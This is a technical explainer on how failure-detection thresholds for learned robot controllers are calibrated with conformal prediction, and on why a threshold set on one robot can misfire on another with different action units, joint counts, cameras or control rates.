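# Robot failure-detection thresholds across different robots, cameras and control rates

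## How a failure threshold is set and what it assumes about the robot

A runtime failure detector monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the attempt seems likely to fail, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person. Most recent detectors for learned robot controllers compute a failure score at each moment of the attempt, which is higher when failure seems more likely, and compare it with a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using ten to nearly a thousand successful attempts. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts an upper limit on how often the alarm will sound during future successful attempts.

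That limit is specific to the robot that made the attempts. On a robot with a different arm, cameras or control rate, the same threshold may trigger an alarm in nearly every successful attempt, or in none of the failed ones. Few researchers have tested this directly, but the simple arithmetic behind the threshold shows how it can fail.

### One rollout, step by step

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested a Franka Emika Panda robot arm on thirteen tabletop tasks. One task was to pick up a marker and place it in a cup within 400 timesteps. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure. The arm's commands came from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands.

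At each query, the policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, discards the rest and queries the policy again. Each query is a replanning step. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used chunks of 16 commands and executed 8 of them for a rope-folding task on a Franka arm. With those settings, a 400-timestep marker rollout has 50 replanning steps, and a detector that scores each one produces a curve of 50 points.

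Suppose the rollout goes wrong. For the first dozen replanning steps, the arm approaches the marker and the score stays low. At step 15, the gripper closes on the end of the marker, which slips out. The policy may continue anyway. In simulation, Gu and colleagues recorded rollouts in which the policy missed the grasp and went straight on to the placing motion. The camera images now look different from those of a successful attempt, and the score rises. If it passes the threshold at step 20, the alarm goes off with 30 replanning steps left.

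Even a simple task can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows the different ways a single policy failed to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early in some rollouts and late in others, sometimes it ended up tilted on the peg, and sometimes the robot never picked it up. Nobody can list all such failures in advance, so many detectors learn what success looks like and treat departures from it as suspect. This approach can lead to false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises at least one alarm.

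A robot's embodiment is its body and control interface, which includes its arms, joints and gripper, and the commands it accepts. Its sensor setup is the set of cameras and other sensors that the policy reads, including their number, placement and settings. Both are hard to hold constant across machines. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the same commanded hand displacement can produce different physical behaviour in two robots, even if both accept commands for the position of the hand.

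### What the scores measure

Detectors differ most in how they compute the score, and one family computes it from the policy's commands. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, proposed STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which measures how much a policy's plan changes from one replanning step to the next. If the policy predicts a chunk of 16 commands and the robot executes 8, the last 8 commands of that chunk cover the same timesteps as the first 8 of the next one. STAC samples many chunks at each replanning step and computes a statistical distance between the old and new predictions for the overlapping timesteps. The hypothesis is that large distances are associated with later failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same score and hypothesis.

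SAFE, the detector of Gu and colleagues, uses the VLA's internal features instead. It takes them from the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into commands. A network of one or two layers, trained on both successful and failed rollouts from several tasks, maps the features to a single score. Gu and colleagues then calibrate the threshold for that score.

FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, needs no examples of failure. It fits a scoring model to successful demonstrations, then applies it to the policy's observations or actions. Its best-performing score, logpZO, uses a model trained to convert familiar observations into random noise from a standard distribution. The score is the squared magnitude of that noise, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations.

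FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines a score for observations with a score for commands. The observation score is the error of a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful rollouts, and it is high when observations are unfamiliar. To compute the command score, the detector samples a batch of action chunks, sorts the predicted hand positions into a grid of cells and calculates their entropy, which is high when the positions are spread thinly over many cells. A few tight clusters give a low score even if they lie far apart, so a policy with several good ways to do a task, such as grasping an object from the side or from above, can still score low. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent replanning steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

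These scores have no natural unit. One version of SAFE keeps its score between 0 and 1, while another adds up its outputs, so its score after t steps can be anywhere from 0 to t. The logpZO score has no upper limit. A score of 3 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of successful rollouts.

### Setting a constant threshold

Conformal calibration turns a set of successful rollouts into a threshold. In its simplest form the threshold is one number for the whole rollout, and Römer and colleagues give the recipe with a proof. Choose the false alarm rate to tolerate, α. Collect n successful rollouts and record the maximum score of each. Sort the n maxima from smallest to largest. The threshold is the one with rank

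⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With n = 20 and α = 0.1, (20 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 rollout maximums, or the second largest. If the two highest-scoring rollouts peaked at 2.8 and 3.1, the threshold is 2.8.

A single score above the threshold raises an alarm, so only the highest of a rollout's 50 scores matters. A new successful rollout can be ranked with the 20 old ones by maximum score, from the lowest to the highest. If nothing sets it apart from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. Its maximum exceeds the threshold only in 20th or 21st place, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score, so the same guarantee holds even for a score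 that is useless for detecting failures.

When α is below 1/(n + 1), the required rank exceeds n and no finite threshold qualifies. The lowest false alarm rate that the recipe can guarantee is therefore 4.8% with 20 rollouts and 9.1% with ten, the number that Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real-world tasks. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn, so an individual threshold can do worse. With 20 rollouts and α = 0.1, about 7% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 20%. The guarantee applies only to successful rollouts and puts no limit on missed failures, because no failed rollouts are used to set the threshold.

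### Thresholds that vary over the rollout

A constant threshold has to be above the highest score in a normal rollout, even at moments when normal scores are low. Römer and colleagues found that scores vary considerably within a rollout and are often lowest at the start. For example, an unusual score of 2 at the start may be a better sign of trouble than a 2.5 during the grasp, but neither would exceed a constant threshold of 2.8.

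FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore use a time-varying band, a mean curve plus a width. Xu and colleagues split the successful rollouts into two groups and average the first group's scores at each timestep to get the mean curve μ(t). For each rollout in the second group, they divide the deviation from that curve at each timestep by a scale function s(t) and take the largest result. The scale function can be larger where successful scores normally vary more. The (1 − α) quantile of those largest deviations is the multiplier h, and the threshold at time t is μ(t) + h·s(t). Because each rollout contributes only its largest deviation, the limit on false alarms still covers the entire rollout.

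Splitting the successful rollouts leaves fewer for estimating each of the band's mean and width. Xu and colleagues had enough for both in simulation, where the nut-and-peg task had 269 successful rollouts for the mean and 629 for the width. An even split of ten real-world rollouts leaves five for the width, and by the counting argument five rollouts cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below one in six. The band also assumes that the robot is at roughly the same stage of the task at timestep 30 in every rollout, so it depends more on the robot's timing than a constant threshold does.

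Römer and colleagues compared both designs with a less demanding one that sets a separate limit at each timestep and doesn't account for the many chances to cross a limit. They averaged results over nominal false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold in FIPER | Limit on false alarms proved? | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time (share of maximum rollout length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
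| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band | yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate limit per timestep | no | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's headline results use the version without a guarantee, which gave the best trade-off on the paper's own measure, one that rewards early detection. The conformal guarantee therefore does not apply to those results. The two guaranteed versions also exceeded their nominal rates. This does not contradict the proof, because most of the test rollouts used deliberately altered conditions that the proof does not cover, with blocks of new sizes or a rope laid out differently.

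### Exchangeability, and where another robot breaks it

The counting argument assumes that nothing sets the new rollout apart from the calibration rollouts. This assumption is formally called exchangeability, and it means that reordering all the rollouts, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. It holds when the rollouts are independent and use the same policy, the same robot and starting positions drawn in the same way.

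The conditions for FIPER's proof are easy to violate, even on one robot. The proof requires that the rollouts used to train the observation score differ from those used for calibration, because a network will usually score familiar rollouts lower than new ones. Römer and colleagues used the same set for both because they had few rollouts and found that this worked well in practice.

Now let the 20 calibration rollouts come from one robot, the source, and the new rollout from another, the target. The scores may shift because the target's commands have different units or sizes, because it runs at a different rate, or because its cameras deliver different images. Whatever the cause, the new maximum is no longer equally likely to take each of the 21 places. Write F_target(x) for the probability that a successful rollout on the target robot has a maximum score of at most x. For a fixed threshold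 c,

false alarm rate on the target = 1 − F_target(c).

The chosen α affects this formula only through c, which depends on the source robot's scores. If the two robots have the same score distribution, the false alarm rate is about α. Otherwise, the error equals the gap between their cumulative distributions at c, and the false alarm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

In an invented example, the maximum scores of successful rollouts are normally distributed on two robots, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on robot A, and mean 6 and standard deviation 2 on robot B. With plenty of calibration data, A's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 2 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 2.82. If the same threshold is used on robot B, it lies 1.59 standard deviations below the mean for successful rollouts, so about 94% of them set off the alarm.

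Using B's threshold on A, by contrast, fails silently. B's 5% threshold is 6 + 1.645 × 2 = 9.29, which is more than 14 standard deviations above the average score of successful rollouts on A, so it never fires there. Suppose that failed rollouts on A score around 4, which A's own threshold would catch almost every time. B's threshold would miss them all, and an engineer who checked only the false alarm rate would not notice, because that rate would be zero.

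Xu and colleagues measured this effect for changes smaller than a new robot. They calibrated bands on a two-armed Franka station under normal conditions and then altered the scene. In one task a towel was crumpled at the start with a spatula beside it, and in another the robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. Most of the scores they tested did worse with the original bands, and in some cases the detector flagged every successful rollout. They suggest that successes in the altered scenes were slower and jerkier and so scored higher, which in the terms above is a shift in F_target. Bands calibrated on successes from the altered scenes did better. In simulation, though, the original bands still worked after a change in camera position.

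Those experiments kept the robot the same. A new robot would probably harm detection at least as much, which can be inferred from them because changing the robot usually changes the scene, the commands and the timing together. The evaluations of SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER do not test this, because all three used thresholds set on the robot being tested. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well failure detectors generalise across embodiments.

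### Ranking failures is separate from calibrating the alarm

A detector can go wrong on a new robot in two ways, which need different fixes. Its scores may no longer separate failures from successes, or they may still separate them as well as before but the threshold is in the wrong place.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC doesn't use a threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling a robot's scores without reordering them leaves it unchanged. The same rescaling can move scores across a fixed threshold and change which rollouts are flagged as failures.

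To see both in the example, let failed rollouts have normally distributed maxima too, with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 on A, and mean 14 and standard deviation 2 on B. The AUROC is then 0.998 on each robot. The alarms behave quite differently:

| Threshold | False alarms on A | Failures detected on A | False alarms on B | Failures detected on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.82, from robot A | 5% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
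| 9.29, from robot B | 0% | 0% | 5% | 99% |

In this case the score needs no retraining. Robot B only needs its own threshold, or a conversion between the two scales.

Ranking and calibration also vary independently in real detectors. Gu and colleagues set SAFE's band on some tasks and tested it on others. With OpenVLA, an open VLA, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, AUROC on the new tasks was only 0.72 to 0.73, but the false alarm rate stayed close to its intended limit. With π0-FAST, another VLA, on the same benchmark, AUROC was higher, at 0.80 to 0.84, but the false alarm rate exceeded its limit. The false alarm curves come from a single random split of the tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

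The score can also become worse at separating failures from successes. On the real Franka arm, the AUROC of SAFE's better version fell from 0.87 on tasks in its training set to 0.64 on new ones, and recalibrating the threshold cannot reverse that drop. Distinguishing this problem from a miscalibrated threshold on a target robot requires failed rollouts as well as successful ones, because successes alone are enough to estimate the false alarm rate but not AUROC.

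## How action units and dimensions change the score

Many detectors compute the failure score from the policy's commands, and the numbers in a command mean different things on different robots. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026), a paper by the Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team and the University of Macau, describes datasets that record the same manipulation as displacements of the robot's hand, joint positions, commands for a humanoid or the motion of a human wrist. If the units change but the threshold doesn't, the false alarm rate can change even though the robot moves exactly as before.

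### What the numbers stand for

A command can give a target or an increment. Suppose a gripper is 40 cm from the robot's base along one axis and moves 4 cm further in eight equal steps. As absolute positions in metres, the commands are 0.405, 0.410 and so on up to 0.440. As increments, each command is 0.005, or 5 if the controller works in millimetres. A robot that accepts joint angles needs commands in radians, with one number per joint. PushT, a simulated benchmark in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target, uses pixel positions between 0 and 512.

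The number of dimensions also varies. A PushT command has two numbers. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) used eight per command in its real-world experiments and seven in simulation. The two-armed ALOHA robot has 14 joints.

### Magnitude and disagreement

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, compute two scores from the action chunks that the policy produces anyway. The first, action chunk magnitude (ACM), treats the whole chunk as one long vector and takes its length:

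ACM(t) = √( Σᵢ ‖a(t+i | t)‖² )

Here a(t+i | t) is the command the policy predicted at timestep t for timestep t+i, and the sum runs over all H commands in the chunk. The idea is that normal progress consists of small, smooth motions, while oversized corrections often come before a failure.

The second score, temporal consistency error (TCE), compares the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. If the robot executes s commands before replanning and each command has D numbers, then

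TCE(t) = 1 / ((H − s)·D) × Σᵢ ‖a(t+i | t−s) − a(t+i | t)‖²

with the sum over the H − s timesteps that both chunks cover. For a policy that predicts only one command at a time, Huang and colleagues use the squared difference between successive commands instead.

Multiplying every command by a factor c multiplies each term under the square root in ACM by c², so ACM is multiplied by c. TCE has no square root, so it is multiplied by c². Switching from metres to millimetres therefore multiplies ACM by a thousand and TCE by a million. For the gripper above, the same increments give an ACM of 0.014 in metres and 14.1 in millimetres.

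The score for the absolute positions in metres is 1.20, because it now mostly measures how far the gripper is from the coordinate origin. Moving the origin would change it. The choice of origin doesn't affect TCE, since a constant offset cancels when one plan is subtracted from the other, but TCE still depends on whether the actions are targets or increments. Suppose two plans start from the same position and their increments differ by δ at every step. The squared disagreement between the increments is δ². The positions differ by δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on, so their mean squared disagreement is 7.5δ² over an overlap of four steps and 25.5δ² over eight. The factor for converting between the two versions therefore changes with the length of the overlap.

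Multiplying every number in every command by the same factor leaves the order of the scores, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. But most commands mix units, so changing one unit can alter the order too. Suppose a seven-number command holds three positions in metres, three rotations in radians and a gripper value between 0 and 1. Two successive plans disagree by 1 cm on one position and by 0.1 radians on one rotation, and the gripper value flips from 0 to 1. The squared disagreements are 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, so the gripper accounts for almost the whole score. If positions are in millimetres instead, the first term becomes 100, and position accounts for almost the whole score.

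ActProbe standardises ACM and TCE by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, then passes them to a small recurrent network that outputs a failure probability. It applies the threshold to the highest probability so far. The final score therefore stays between 0 and 1 on any robot, but standardising doesn't remove the factor c if the mean and standard deviation still come from the source robot. Suppose TCE and ACM each have a standard deviation of half their mean on the source robot. On a target robot whose commands are twice as large, an average TCE would enter the network six standard deviations above the source mean, and an average ACM would enter it two above. The network's output for such inputs depends on its training and can't be derived algebraically.

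### Before or after the policy scales its actions

Developers who train one policy on data from several robots often bring the numbers to a common scale first. The pipeline in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* has an option to scale hand and joint quantities with statistics of the dataset they came from, and otherwise leaves them in physical units. One simple version uses the dataset's mean m and standard deviation s for each dimension. The policy learns to predict

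z = (a − m) / s,

and the software converts each prediction back with a = m + s·z before sending it to the robot.

A detector can compute its score from the scaled actions z or the physical actions a. Suppose that hand increments have a standard deviation of 1 cm per step in robot A's training data and 5 cm in robot B's, and that two successive plans disagree by 0.2 in scaled units on both robots. Computed on z, the score is the squared disagreement, 0.04, on each robot. Computed on a, the plans are 2 mm apart on A and 1 cm apart on B, so B's score is 25 times A's. An engineer who reuses robot A's threshold on robot B would therefore do better to compute the score on z.

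Scores computed on z depend on statistics from the training data, which fine-tuning on a new dataset may replace. If the new demonstrations are faster, s grows, and the same physical disagreement on the same robot gets a lower score. A dimension that hardly moves in the data, such as a wrist rotation the task never needs, has a very small s, so a tiny wobble in it can dominate the total. The mean cancels in TCE, but ACM on z measures how far the commands are from the dataset's average command.

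Scaling the commands makes their typical size similar on each robot, but it doesn't give the scores the same distribution. The false alarm rate depends on the largest disagreement in each successful rollout, and one policy may revise its plans more than another even if both make movements of the same size.

*One Policy, Many Embodiments* also offers a more thorough solution. Its policy predicts how the hand and the grasp centre will move in the camera's coordinate frame, and a separate module converts that motion into commands for the particular robot. A detector could score the predicted motion before it is converted, so the motions of all robots would be in the same coordinates. The paper proposes this representation for control, and its value for failure detection is an inference.

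### Entropy and distances between batches of plans

Other detectors sample many action chunks at once and measure how spread out they are. The standard measure for continuous quantities is differential entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability density. Multiplying each of D numbers by c spreads the same probability over a volume c^D times as large, so the density falls by that factor everywhere and the entropy rises by D log c.

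Changing the action units adds a fixed amount to the score, so dividing the score by a constant can't undo it. Converting three hand coordinates from metres to millimetres adds 3 × log₂ 1000, or 29.9 bits, at every predicted timestep. Multiplying 14 joint values by the same factor would add 139.5 bits.

FIPER's entropy score, the sum of the entropies at each predicted timestep, avoids this shift because Römer and colleagues scale its grid cells to the robot's data. For each hand coordinate, they find the range of the commands across the calibration rollouts and make each cell a fixed fraction of that range. If the commands and the calibration rollouts both change from metres to millimetres, the cells grow by the same factor as the commands and the score stays the same.

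The engineer loses that protection by carrying the cell sizes over to the target robot along with the threshold. If the target's samples are spread much more widely, nearly every sample falls in its own cell. With 32 samples, the entropy is then close to its maximum of log₂ 32, or 5 bits per timestep, whether the rollout is going well or badly. If the target's samples are spread much less widely, they all fall in one cell and the score is zero.

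Recalculating the cells on the target robot stops the score from depending on units, but makes it depend on the size of the workspace. With a cell fraction of 0.025, a robot whose calibration commands span 40 cm has 1 cm cells, and one whose commands span 80 cm has 2 cm cells. The same uncertainty about where to grasp then gives a lower score on the second robot.

The right fraction also depends on the policy. Seligmann and colleagues ran FIPER's entropy score on two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with the same six real-world tasks. They had to tune the fraction separately for each policy, to 0.025 for π0.5 and 0.0005 for X-VLA. In simulation, the values were 0.1 and 0.0001. The fiftyfold difference in the real-world values suggests that dividing by the range of motion still leaves a good deal of variation.

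Römer and colleagues based the score on hand positions to save computation and make it easier to interpret. Uncertainty about the hand's path is uncertainty about where the policy will move the hand, whereas uncertainty about joint velocities may not matter to the task. They also tried adding the hand's orientation and saw no improvement. A policy that outputs joint angles or velocities can be scored in the same way, using forward kinematics to calculate the hand's position from the joints.

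How STAC, the detector from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, responds to c depends on the statistical distance it uses to compare the old and new batches of plans. When Seligmann and colleagues ran STAC as a baseline, they followed its developers' recommendation and used the maximum mean discrepancy. This starts from a similarity between two samples x and y,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ),

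which is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared distance between the batches is the average similarity within the old batch, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between them. The bandwidth σ decides what counts as distant, and the recommended rule sets it to the median distance between samples.

Multiplying all actions by c multiplies both ‖x − y‖ and the median by c, so the ratio in the exponent and the score don't change. This holds only if the median comes from the target robot's samples. If σ stays fixed at the source robot's value and the target's commands are much larger, every pair of different samples has a similarity near 0, and consistent and inconsistent plans get almost the same score. If the target's commands are much smaller, every similarity is near 1, and the score is always close to zero. Dividing by the median also doesn't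 correct for mixed units, because it rescales every dimension by the same factor.

A score that is independent of units can still detect failures poorly. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated STAC on 20 successful rollouts per task for a 5% false alarm rate. On five of the six real tasks, it detected no failures with X-VLA and between 7% and 74% of failures with π0.5.

### Adding joints and arms

The number of dimensions affects sums and averages differently. ACM is a sum under a square root, so if all the numbers are of similar size, it grows with √(H·D). Going from 7 to 14 joints raises it by 41%. A longer chunk also raises ACM. With Seligmann and colleagues' settings, π0.5 predicts 20 commands at a time and X-VLA predicts 30, which would make X-VLA's ACM 22% larger for movements of the same size. Entropy also adds up across dimensions, so 14 independent, equally uncertain dimensions have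 twice the entropy of 7.

TCE divides by D, the number of action dimensions, so its average value stays about the same as D grows, but an error in a single joint counts for less. If one joint's plan is wrong by e and the others agree, the squared disagreement is e²/7 on a seven-joint arm and e²/14 on a 14-joint robot. When a two-armed robot makes an error with one arm while the other rests, its score is therefore half what the same error would produce on a single arm, and a threshold set on the single arm may be too high to detect it.

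Averaging squared errors over more joints also makes the score vary less during normal operation. If the joints' errors are independent and normally distributed with zero mean and variance v, their mean square at a single timestep averages v on both robots, but its standard deviation is 0.53v with 7 joints and 0.38v with 14. A limit two standard deviations above the average would be 2.07v on the 7-joint robot and 1.76v on the 14-joint robot. Using 2.07v on the 14-joint robot would make the limit looser than necessary, while using 1.76v on the 7-joint robot would cause extra false alarms.

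Software that supports several robots can accidentally introduce a similar error. In *One Policy, Many Embodiments*, single-arm and two-arm data share a common layout, and a mask marks the slots that a single arm doesn't use. A detector that ignored such a mask and included the unused slots in its average would lower every single-arm score.

### Dividing by the range of motion

Seligmann and colleagues designed a score that avoids several of these problems. Their action chunk consistency (ACC) also measures disagreement between overlapping chunks, but divides it by how far the robot plans to move. For each dimension d, they take the difference between the largest and smallest value in the overlapping part of the new chunk:

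v_d = max( largest a_d − smallest a_d , v_min )

They then average the absolute disagreement over the overlapping timesteps, divide it by v_d and average over the dimensions:

ACC = (1/D) × Σ_d ( mean |old plan − new plan| in dimension d ) / v_d

Replanning also happens in successful rollouts, so the result is smoothed heavily. Each new running score is 0.1 times the new value plus 0.9 times the previous score.

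If the hand is about to move 10 cm along each axis and two plans for it differ by 1 cm on average, ACC is 0.1. The score is the same in metres and millimetres because changing units multiplies both the disagreement and the range by c. If the hand is about to move only 1 cm, as when inserting a peg, the same disagreement gives an ACC of 1. The score is designed this way because a 1 cm error matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.

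The score uses only the three coordinates of the hand's predicted absolute position, which can be calculated for any control method. This removes the differences between joint angles and hand poses, targets and increments, and 7 and 14 dimensions, and it avoids adding radians and gripper values to metres. On a two-armed robot, averaging over both hands would still halve an error confined to one of them. ACC also keeps any remaining difference in relative disagreement, so if one robot's policy normally revises its plans by 5% of the movement and another's by 20%, they need different thresholds. The range also depends on how much time the overlap covers, and therefore on the control rate.

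The minimum v_min makes the score depend on physical units again. Without it, tiny fluctuations in the plans of a robot at rest would produce a huge score, because the range would be close to zero. Seligmann and colleagues use 0.01 on real robots and 0.001 in simulation, and give no unit. If positions are in metres, these are 1 cm and 1 mm. With v_min at 1 cm, a resting arm whose plans cover 0.5 mm and disagree by 0.5 mm has a score of 0.05. If an engineer switches to millimetres and leaves v_min at 0.01, the minimum no longer has any effect and the score rises to 1.

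The right minimum also depends on the robot. On an arm with ten times as much jitter, the score at rest would be 0.5 with v_min still at 1 cm. Scores at rest affect the threshold because the policies in these experiments return to a home position after finishing and stay there until time runs out, so every quick success includes a period of rest. On a real block-stacking task, detection became sharply worse when v_min was below 0.01, while smaller values worked well in simulation, where sensors are less noisy. Seligmann and colleagues recommend plotting the score on calibration rollouts and raising v_min until the score no longer inflates when the robot is nearly stationary, which in practice means retuning v_min for each new robot.

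The study compared ACC with and without the division by range, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Like AUROC, this measure needs no threshold and is 1 for perfect separation. On the real tasks the division helped a little, with the area rising in nine of twelve combinations of task and policy, staying level in two and falling in one, from 0.90 to 0.83. The largest gain, from 0.75 to 0.96, was with X-VLA on long simulated tasks. These results concern ranking within one setting, and show that the division makes movements of different speeds within a task easier to compare. They are little evidence of whether a threshold would hold on another robot, because the study set its thresholds from successful rollouts of the task being tested.

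### Pixels and joint positions in one study

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) used SafeContract, a monitoring tool that reads only the commands, to apply the same scores to tasks with very different units across 450 simulated episodes. Diffusion Policy, which generates smooth continuous commands, and VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned set of discrete codes, each ran 200 episodes of PushT. ACT ran 50 episodes of a cube-transfer task with the 14-joint ALOHA robot. Gupta also ran all three policies with SafeContract correcting commands that broke its limits, and found no statistically significant change in success.

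Three of the scores are relevant here. Jerk, the third derivative of the commands, measures abruptness and grows in proportion to c. The reversal rate is the share of timestep–joint pairs in which the command changes direction. Velocity violations are steps in which a command changes by more than a limit that Gupta derived from demonstrations.

| | Diffusion Policy, PushT | VQ-BeT, PushT | ACT, ALOHA |
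|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per command | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Success rate without correction | 58% | 56.5% | 62% |
| Mean jerk | 8.0 | 21.6 | 0.054 |
| AUROC, reversal rate | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, jerk | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, velocity violations | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Mean jerk on PushT is about 150 to 400 times the value on ALOHA. Most of that gap presumably comes from measuring PushT in pixels and ALOHA in joint positions. Gupta didn't test one task's jerk threshold on the other, but judging by the means, a PushT threshold would almost never fire on ALOHA, and an ALOHA threshold would fire on nearly every PushT episode. Within PushT, VQ-BeT's jerk was 2.7 times the other policy's, although both policies shared the task, the pixel scale and the random seeds. A jerk threshold may therefore have to change even when only the policy does.

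Velocity violations show that removing units doesn't guarantee a useful score. The limits came from demonstrations, so a violation on any task means roughly the same thing, an unusually fast command. But the violation count ranked failures little better than chance on ALOHA and slightly worse than chance for Diffusion Policy. Gupta attributes the Diffusion Policy result to larger, more confident motions in successful episodes. Huang and colleagues built ACM on the opposite expectation, that large commands are a sign of trouble. Violations measure speed and ACM measures command size, but the conflict suggests that whether large or fast commands indicate failure or success may depend on the policy and task.

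Reversal rate did best for all three policies, and Gupta calls it a universal failure predictor. Its theoretical advantage is that multiplying commands by a positive constant c doesn't change their direction. Gupta describes a reversal as a change of sign in the action, but PushT positions run from 0 to 512 and never change sign, so the count presumably uses the differences between successive commands. Such a count is sensitive to noise in stationary joints, which could inflate it on a robot with an idle arm.

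The evidence for universality is thin. The AUROCs come from 100 episodes for each PushT policy and 50 for ALOHA, where the 95% interval for reversal rate's AUROC runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The policy, task, robot and units all differ between PushT and ALOHA, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of them. Gupta acknowledges part of this problem for jerk, whose AUROC is lower for the continuous policies than for the discrete one. The study has one author and tested no real robots. It also computes each score over a complete episode, so the AUROCs measure how well failures can be recognised afterwards. An alarm during the rollout would have to rely on less data.

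The threshold may need to change from robot to robot even if reversal rate ranks failures well on each one, because commands in successful episodes on one robot may reverse direction as often as those in failed episodes on another. Gupta doesn't test the same threshold across robots.

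## How control frequency and episode length change the false alarm rate

Two robots that accept commands in the same units can still need different thresholds, because most detectors count time in steps. A step lasts 100 ms on a robot that receives ten commands a second and 50 ms on one that receives twenty. The duration of a step affects how many scores a rollout produces and how large those scores are.

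### Steps and seconds

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 20 Hz, or 20 commands a second, on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The policy predicts 16 commands at a time and the robot executes all of them, so it replans every 0.8 seconds. Episodes averaged 1,327 steps, or 66 seconds, with 83 replanning steps. Step limits vary widely between tasks. For example, the limit is 600 steps (30 seconds) for setting a mug under a coffee machine and 4,050 (over three minutes) for reheating a waffle.

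The real Franka tasks in *SAFE* ran for 200 steps when the robot had to close a drawer and 500 when it had to unfold a cloth. A step count doesn't determine a duration, since 200 steps take 10 seconds at 20 Hz and 20 seconds at 10 Hz. It doesn't determine the number of scores either, because many detectors compute one score per query:

number of scores = duration × control frequency / commands executed per query.

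In a 30-second task, a robot that runs at 10 Hz and executes five commands per query replans every 0.5 seconds and produces 60 scores. A robot that runs at 50 Hz and executes ten commands per query replans every 0.2 seconds and produces 150 scores.

Computing time also limits how often a robot can replan. Seligmann and colleagues measured 77 ms per query for π0.5 and 136 ms for X-VLA on the same graphics card. A robot that waits for each query to finish can therefore replan at most 13 times a second with π0.5 and seven times a second with X-VLA.

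### More scores give more chances of a false alarm

Suppose that each score in a successful rollout exceeds the threshold with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in n scores is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is 9.5% for 100 scores and 39% for 500.

A conformal threshold accounts for the number of scores per rollout on the source robot, because it is set from the highest score in each complete rollout, but it doesn't adjust for a different number on the target. If the scores are independent and the target produces k times as many per rollout, a false alarm rate of α becomes 1 − (1 − α)^k. A threshold set for 5% then gives 9.8% with twice as many scores and 23% with five times as many. With half as many, it gives 2.5%, so the threshold is higher than necessary and may miss failures.

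Real scores are correlated because the camera images and the plan change little between queries. If, as a simple model, scores come in runs of ten identical values, then 500 scores amount to 50 independent ones, and the false alarm rate is 4.9% instead of 39%.

In this model, doubling the time the robot works raises the number of runs from 50 to 100 and the false alarm rate from 4.9% to 9.5%. If the robot instead replans twice as often during the same motion, each run may contain 20 scores instead of ten, which would leave the rate at 4.9%. Longer episodes therefore increase false alarms more reliably than faster replanning does.

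Replanning more often adds new scores between the existing ones, which can raise a rollout's maximum score but never lower it. Many VLAs also generate actions from random noise, so their internal features differ slightly at each query, even for the same observation. This variation gives each query a new chance of crossing the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues avoid it in their feature-based score by always computing the features from the same noise sample.

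Running two detectors together also adds chances for a false alarm. VLA-FAIL, the full detector of Seligmann and colleagues, raises an alarm if either ACC or the feature-based score crosses its threshold. If each has a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

### The time step changes the size of the score

Control frequency also changes scores that depend on differences between successive commands. For example, a hand might move smoothly at 10 cm per second, with a jerk of 1 metre per second cubed. The third difference, which is the change in the change in the increment, measures jerk per step.

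| Computed from hand positions | At 10 Hz | At 20 Hz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | 10 mm | 5 mm | 1/2 |
| Squared increment | 100 mm² | 25 mm² | 1/4 |
| Third difference | 1 mm | 0.125 mm | 1/8 |

A threshold on the third difference that suits the 10 Hz robot would almost never trigger an alarm at 20 Hz. If a threshold set at 20 Hz were used at 10 Hz, the scores would be eight times too high, and nearly every successful rollout could set off the alarm. Doubling the control rate also doubles the number of scores, which gives more chances for a false alarm, but this effect is usually much smaller than the change in the scores.

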